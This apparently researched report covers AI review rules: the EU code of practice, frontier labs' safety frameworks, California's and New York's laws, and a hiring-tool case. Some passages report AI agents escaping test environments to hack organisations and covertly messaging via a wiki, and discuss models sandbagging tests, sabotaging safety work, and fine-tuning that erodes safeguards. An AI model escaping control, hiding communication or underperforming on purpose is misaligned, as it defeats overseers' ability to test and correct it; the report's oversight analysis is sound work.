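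The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use these models. In July 2025, a note by the chapter's chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

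The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Training the same model on 5 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

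### From the framework to release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. It first writes a safety and security framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces systemic risks. The framework defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, and the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier that any of them has reached so far.

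The developer must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release, so by 15 February. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy within five business days.

The framework also assigns responsibility for managing risk. One way to satisfy the code is to ensure, among other things, that the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for dividing these roles.

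During development, the developer runs lighter evaluations at trigger points it has chosen and justified in the framework. The trigger points can be based on time, training compute, the stage of development or who has access to the model. For example, the developer might test hacking skills after 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations. If the second test shows a sudden jump, the developer should broaden the assessment or start a full one. The code doesn't set a maximum gap between tests.

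The full assessment before release has four steps:

1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Compare the results with the acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin.
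4. If a risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the process.

The tests must bring out the model's full abilities and minimise the chance that it deliberately underperforms. With limited exceptions, independent evaluators must test the model too. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Testing would therefore have to start by about 1 February, and earlier if the developer wanted time to fix any problems.

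The developer can go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It sets the criteria for acceptability itself, as under Article 9, but the code requires it to justify them to the AI Office before anything goes wrong.

The developer's Model Report is normally due by the day of release. It includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and plans for developing the model over the next six months. It also describes the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for acceptable risk would no longer hold. In effect, the developer defines some of the events that trigger a new assessment. For example, if its case assumes that the model cannot browse the web, adding a browser requires a new assessment.

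A developer that provides an interim report without delay can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office sees the test results.

### Monitoring and incident reports

After release, the developer gathers information on how the model behaves and how people use it. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, offering rewards for finding bugs, and checking forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one. Evaluators can publish their findings, though the developer can usually delay publication by up to 30 business days.

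Monitoring lasts until the developer takes the model off the market. This is a weak end point for downloadable models, because users can keep running their copies afterward.

If a model contributes to a serious incident, or the developer suspects this with reasonable likelihood, the first report is due within these limits, except in exceptional circumstances:

| Consequence | Deadline after the developer learns of the model's involvement |
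|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer then reports at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submits a final report within 60 days after that. Most of these deadlines match those for high-risk systems, but the five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is specific to the code.

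### When a new review is due

The framework and the Model Report have separate triggers:

| | Framework | Model Report |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar trigger | Assessment every 12 months, starting from the model's release | Update at least every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable on the market |
| Event trigger | Reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the developer's adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined | Reasonable grounds to believe that the case for acceptable risk has been materially undermined |
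| Examples of events | Material changes in how the developer builds models; incidents or near misses that suggest unacceptable risk; material changes in a model's risks, such as weaker safeguards | A condition named in the report occurs; material changes in the model's abilities, tools or use; serious incidents or near misses; developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests |
| Timing | Assessment at whichever trigger comes first, then any update without undue delay | Before release if the developer deliberately changes the model; otherwise within a reasonable time |

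The developer must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. A new Model Report requires a new full assessment, although the developer can reuse parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

The developer can skip the six-month update in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
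- The model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for every systemic risk identified.

If the developer releases its model on 1 March and changes nothing, no report update is due on 1 September. If it adds a web browser on 10 May that materially changes what the model can do, it must complete a full assessment and update the report before 10 May. Counting six months from that date, the next report update would be due by 10 November.

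The code makes clear how calendar and event triggers combine, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 joins them with an ambiguous "or". Under the code, the framework assessment is due at the calendar deadline or the triggering event, "whichever is sooner", and the six-month rule for Model Reports applies in addition to the event triggers.

The exceptions leave gaps. An unchanged model can become more dangerous if users find a way around its safeguards. This should trigger an update, but only if the developer notices, because no scheduled update would require it to check. The second exception relies on a forecast, and the code doesn't specify what happens if the new model is delayed. After the new model is released, the old one may no longer be among the developer's most capable, so its six-month updates can end while it still has millions of users.

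### Similarly safe or safer models

A developer that releases many versions can compare a new one with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have gone on the market before the code was published or have completed a full assessment, with its report submitted to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

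The new version counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to occur.
2. The new version's scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

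Suppose the reference model scores 62% on a hacking benchmark and 40% on a biology benchmark, and the new version scores 61% and 47%. The new version might qualify for cyberattack risk but probably not for biological risk. The developer could then skip independent evaluation of its hacking skills, but not of its knowledge of biology. The developer would still have to provide updates every six months, because that exemption requires the model to qualify for every risk. It would also have to explain the comparison in the Model Report.

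If the reference model loses its status, for example because an incident reveals an unacceptable risk, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped.

Small increases could add up here too. If each new version became the reference for the next, ten increases of one percentage point could raise the hacking score from 62% to 72%. The code requires a safety margin but, unlike the FDA's guidance, does not clearly rule out such a chain.

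### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

Many companies fine-tune a model they did not build, training it further on their own data. In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on when this makes a company the provider of a new model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the guidelines are not binding, but that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A company can become a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change if:

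compute used for the modification / compute used to train the original model > 1/3

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, so that the threshold is 10^25. The companies below are invented:

| Modification | Operations | Share of original | Presumed to be a new provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital fine-tunes the model on medical letters | 3 × 10^21 | 0.01% | No |
| A software company trains it extensively on code | 5 × 10^24 | 17% | No |
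| Another AI developer continues its general training | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a company can neither find out nor estimate the figure, it uses a limit of a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The software company would exceed the limit for systemic-risk models, so it could become a provider simply because it did not know the original developer's training compute.

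According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a company normally has to document only its own modification, including the data and compute it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

The main objection to the test is that fine-tuning compute is a poor measure of risk. A company might use 3 × 10^20 operations, or 0.001% of the original compute in this example, to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Giving the model new tools or more time to reason uses no training compute. The code supports the objection, because it lists further training, additional tools and more computing power during use as changes that could require a new Model Report, and it sets no minimum amount of training compute for any of them.

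Companies can apply the test with one division, and it spares thousands of small businesses that adapt models for ordinary tasks. But it is only a presumption. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the guidelines contain qualitative criteria as well as numbers, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The original developer must also make its safeguards robust against fine-tuning, but it has little control over what people do to a model once they can download it.

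The thresholds are policy choices, and the Commission has already raised one of them. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) shows that the Commission's working paper suggested 10^22 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The final guidelines use 10^23, according to PPC Land.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories in early 2026.

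Companies that do not sign the code must still comply with the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. They are not bound by the code's six-month and 12-month intervals, but they would have to persuade the AI Office that their own arrangements are sufficient. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that signatories are expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

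### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, order developers to reduce risks and, if necessary, have a model withdrawn or recalled (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can also fine developers, including for misleading answers, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, the same general limit as for high-risk systems. Its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

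The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 providers. Most were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to Cornelißen.

The first major test involves AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions in November about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The last question relates closely to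 the code, which can require a new Model Report after serious incidents and near misses.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. The code supports a broad reading of the Act, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout the lifecycle, including before release, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the exemption applies, the AI Office may have little power to enforce the lighter evaluations during development, even though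 some of the most serious risks now arise then.

### What outsiders can check

No full Model Report or update appears to be public. Developers have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and don't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe model. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports on OpenAI's July 2026 account of how its work follows the code, but such an account can't replace the evidence in a Model Report.

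Incident reports are equally hard to check. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. It did not say when it received the report, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

The AI Office can see more, but it still relies heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament that calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. Publishing the date of each Model Report and update would be a much smaller step, and would let outsiders see how often developers update their reports without revealing trade secrets.

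## Frontier developers' own frameworks and the California and New York laws

Several developers promised to reassess their most advanced models before any law required it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic tried out the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies.

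Frontier developers' frameworks describe which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for, which safeguards it adds and when it tests again. Early versions set numerical triggers, such as a fourfold increase in effective compute. Newer versions rely mostly on the developer's judgement of whether a model has become significantly more capable or more dangerous. California has required large developers to publish and follow such a framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027.

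### From effective compute to judgement

Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the training methods:

effective compute = training operations × relative efficiency of the methods

Suppose a model takes 10^25 operations to train. Its successor takes 2 × 10^25 and uses better algorithms that get twice as much out of each operation. The successor's effective compute is 2 × 2 = 4 times the first model's, although the number of operations only doubled.

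Anthropic used this measure in its first policy. OpenAI (2023) followed in December of that year, and Google DeepMind (2024) the next May.

| Developer | Triggers in the first version | Triggers in a recent version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Version 3.4 (2026): a report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of a significantly more capable released model or a significantly riskier internal one |
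| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Version 2 (2025): a new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Version 3.0 (2025): the first release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |

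Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, the new version reorganised the section on risk management, but the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

The numerical triggers required more frequent assessments when progress was faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a year in which compute and efficiency each triple, so that effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, Anthropic's old trigger would have required a new assessment about every seven and a half months, OpenAI's about every four months and Google DeepMind's about every ten. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and each of these intervals would halve. The interval set by a calendar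 trigger would not change, so effective compute would grow ninefold between two reports published six months apart.

Effective compute also has weaknesses as a trigger. It relies on an estimate of efficiency and, like the EU's one-third test for fine-tuning, misses gains from new tools. Anthropic's three-month rule was meant to catch these gains.

Anthropic missed that deadline at least once. In October 2024, it acknowledged in its public log of changes to the policy that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

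Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, because the three-month schedule had led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a reasonable argument for a longer interval, and the three-day delay was trivial. But outsiders can recognise a missed deadline much more easily than they can show that Anthropic wrongly decided that a model was not "significantly more capable".

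In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the compute rule with regular Risk Reports, which cover all its released models and some internal ones. A new release no longer requires a full report. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis only if it determines the model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

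### Internal use and changed conditions

Developers use some of their strongest models for their own research before releasing them, or without ever doing so. Such a model could sabotage safety tests or influence how the company trains later models, so a review triggered only by release would come too late.

Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed publicly. The requirement covers risks from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and from automated research. If Anthropic started using a model on 1 March and made this determination on 15 April, the analysis would be due by 15 May, 75 days after the model went into use. The policy sets no deadline for the determination, so the delay could be longer.

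OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says the attention to misalignment during internal use is much better than the first version's single sentence on alignment, but finds the proposed safeguards inadequate. Google DeepMind extended its oversight of internal deployments in version 3.0 of its framework, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

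OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that tests before release can prompt a developer to respond. In early August 2026, a few days of internal evaluations found large advances in the model's coding and cybersecurity skills. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model in September.

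Internal triggers have become more important at Anthropic since 30 November. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. During the pause, a trigger tied to public release will not require any analysis of those models, however capable they become.

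OpenAI has the clearest rule on changes to how people can use an existing model. It requires a new assessment if a significant change, such as releasing the model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards in line with its latest Risk Report or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next Risk Report. If it loosened a safeguard shortly after publishing a report, the public might not learn of the change for almost six months. The EU code of practice, by contrast, requires a developer to update its report before deliberately making a change that undermines its safety case.

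### What California's SB 53 makes binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, which train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

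A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model helping with biological weapons or evading its developer's control.

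| Duty | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review the framework and update it as appropriate | Calendar | At least once a year |
| Publish the changed framework and a justification | A material modification of the framework | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report with summaries of the risk assessments | Release of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version | By the time of release |
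| Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Calendar | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |

The yearly review covers the developer's framework, not its individual models, so a developer could confirm each year that its procedures are sound without retesting a model it released two years earlier. The transparency report doesn't fill this gap because it is due only when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model.

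SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified" either. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides which modifications count as substantial. Suppose it chooses a rise of five percentage points on a hacking benchmark as its threshold. An update that raises the score from 62% to 66% would not require a new report, but one that raises it to 68% would. If the developer instead promises to consider "all relevant factors", the attorney general would find it much harder to prove that a report was missing.

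The summaries on internal use are the law's most unusual feature, because they give a government agency information about models the public may never see. But the developer can choose another "reasonable" interval instead of three months, and the state receives only a summary, not the underlying evidence. The summaries aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them with what the developer later says about its models.

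Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue. Developers must comply with their published frameworks, so a promise can become enforceable once it is in the framework, but developers can decide which promises to include. Anthropic says in its policy that it addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so publishing Risk Reports every three to six months is not necessarily a legal duty. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for California's law and the EU code. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, which includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

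This separation has an advantage, because companies may promise more if missing a target doesn't automatically break the law, but it also makes it harder to tell which promises they have to keep. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer could still face penalties for misrepresenting its models in a voluntary report.

An early dispute about SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied violating the law, arguing that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore partly about assessing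 autonomy. If a safeguard depends on long-range autonomy, the developer needs a reliable test for it, and the framework has to make clear what happens if there is no such test.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it close to California's law. Both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue.

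The amended act has the same main review triggers as SB 53. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and report on new or substantially modified frontier models when they release them. They must also send the state periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer that already complies with SB 53 can probably reuse most of its documents.

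The two laws differ more in supervision. New York is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Developers there will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties in New York are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

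The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed this prohibition. Like California, New York will require developers to assess catastrophic risks and disclose the results, but it won't set a level of risk at which they have to stop.

### Whether compute is still a good trigger

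Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan has access to the actual figures. His account weakens the assumption behind both state laws that the most dangerous models take the most computation to train.

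backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes Kaplan's remark that many of the models used "considerably less", and cites a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. This matters because California counts those later stages too. A Claude model below 10^26 operations is therefore not a frontier model under SB 53, and releasing it does not in itself require a transparency report.

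Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. A reply to backslashN points out that Kaplan wrote about most models, not all, and that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold. One such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer. But its framework and reports then have to cover only the models above the threshold, although a smaller model could be more dangerous. If a developer trains one model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a better-designed one with 8 × 10^25, SB 53 requires a transparency report only for the first, even if the second is better at hacking. Both are above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

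Outsiders often can't tell which models exceed the compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Our World in Data presents, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations to train, more than nine times the threshold. But about half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Kaplan says public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish their training compute, so a missing report is as hard to interpret as a missing bias audit in New York City.

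There is still a good case for keeping a compute threshold. A developer can plan and measure compute before a model is finished, while tests of dangerous capabilities need a working model, which might deliberately underperform on them. Compute is also harder to dispute than a "significant" increase in capability. A threshold also exempts the many companies whose models are far from the frontier.

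Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan supports sharing this figure and has published Anthropic's. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its model much more capable by expanding that stage. Kaplan also warns that the measure is easy to game.

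Kaplan's figures are a stronger argument against using compute alone than against using it at all. He calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments. A law could keep 10^26 operations as an automatic trigger and add a second trigger for smaller models that match the capabilities of those already covered. The developer's judgement would affect only the second trigger, so it could not exempt a model that exceeded the first.

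California could also lower its threshold. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover more models, while the $500 million revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties. They would still have to publish basic transparency reports, which would add some work. California would also have to lower the threshold again as training methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

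### What METR could establish from a Risk Report

Periodic reporting can show outside reviewers capability gains that a report limited to released models would omit. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report assessed the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

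Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

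This reasoning affects how long the conclusion stays valid. If the risk was low because of good safeguards, the assessment might hold for the next model, but if it was low because of limited capabilities, the assessment could expire as soon as Anthropic trained a more capable model, even the day after the report came out. A six-month interval is poorly suited to such a conclusion, so keeping the assessment current depends largely on whether Anthropic notices and acknowledges the increase in capability between reports.

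Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the published report could have been too confident in that monitoring.

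METR had much more access for its next report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risks of AI that automates research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. This concern is legitimate, especially for evidence about the speed of AI progress, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement instead of checking it.

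METR published the first review 97 days after the date on which the Risk Report assessed the models, and the second after 113 days. Anthropic allows itself a month between that date and publication, and even that "seems like quite a while" to thezvi, given how quickly models now change.

Five days after METR's second review, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for automated research. The threshold covers AI that could replace all of the company's research staff at competitive cost, or an actual or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the stock market filing, in which Anthropic based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not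 meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear when outside review becomes compulsory. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits information needed to judge the risk. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that the requirement does not yet apply. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, can request an external review even when the policy does not require one.

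## Which changes to a hiring tool would trigger a new review

Many companies rent a general-purpose model and build their own products on it. When the supplier updates the model, a product can behave differently even though its own code has not changed. A tool that ranks job applicants is a useful test of the review rules because a small change in its behaviour can decide who gets an interview.

### How updates change a model's behaviour

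Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 language models act as hiring managers. They used about 6,000 real US job adverts to create 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. For each applicant, the model answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, returned a yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants. An employer that upgraded to GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, would have had a gap of 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants. A second upgrade, to GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, would have left no significant gap.

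Newer models were not always more neutral. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant racial gap, but the later Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Black applicants by 0.70 points. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women by 5.80 points, the largest gender gap in the study, which an employer testing only for racial bias would have missed. Gao and colleagues used one fixed prompt and one-word answers, so a complete hiring tool might behave differently.

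A hiring tool can become more accurate without becoming fairer. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared 12 model versions and found that they became better at matching applicants to jobs, but bias related to educational background persisted.

Smaller updates can also cause problems. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three releases of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3 on how well they followed the requirements of various tasks. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. For example, a vendor might not instruct its hiring tool to ignore career breaks because the current model already does, and then find that a new model penalises candidates for them.

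According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), fine-tuning a model on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken its safety training, and filters that look for harmful content cannot catch such examples. For instance, a recruiter might ask a hiring tool to mark down applicants who seem likely to take parental leave. The original model might refuse, but a version fine-tuned on ordinary CVs might comply, and a test of ranking accuracy would not reveal the change.

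A single safety test might not reveal it either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that safety results varied surprisingly even after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A vendor should therefore repeat the test under slightly different conditions before relying on a passing result.

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Qi and colleagues showed the same year that fine-tuning could compromise safety even when users did not intend it.

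### Six events under four sets of rules

Suppose a vendor builds a hiring tool on a supplier's general-purpose model and sells it to a retailer. The tool ranks applicants, and recruiters read the applications before deciding whom to interview. It is early 2028, and both the EU's high-risk rules and Colorado's new law apply. The vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and uses the NIST framework. In its original assessment, the vendor did not plan for any of the events below.

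In the table, "required" means the rules call for a new assessment, "judgement" means the company decides whether or when to do one, and "nothing" means no new assessment is due, although other duties may apply.

| Event | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | EU AI Act: risk assessment | EU AI Act: conformity assessment | Colorado's SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model version | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Nothing, but notice if the update is material |
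| The vendor retrains the tool on new data | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Nothing, but notice if the update is material |
| The tool starts rejecting applicants without human review | Required | Judgement | Required | Required | Nothing, but notice if the vendor changes the intended use |
| The retailer uses the tool in another EU country | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Nothing |
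| The applicant pool drifts | Judgement | Judgement | Required once monitoring shows a new risk | Nothing | Nothing |
| A year passes without incident | Judgement | Judgement | Regular review required, interval left to judgement | Nothing | Nothing |

The table uses the stricter reading of ISO/IEC 42001 clause 8.2, under which a scheduled review does not replace the review required after a significant change. The NIST column is the same in every row because the framework is voluntary and sets no thresholds.

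The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* never requires an assessment, but it does create a record of changes. A developer must notify deployers of "material updates" within a reasonable time. These include new versions that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, are likely to materially affect the tool's outputs or performance in its intended use. The developer must also keep version numbers, change logs and its notices for at least three years. An investigator could therefore find out which version rejected an applicant, even if nobody had tested that version for bias.

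#### Rejection without human review

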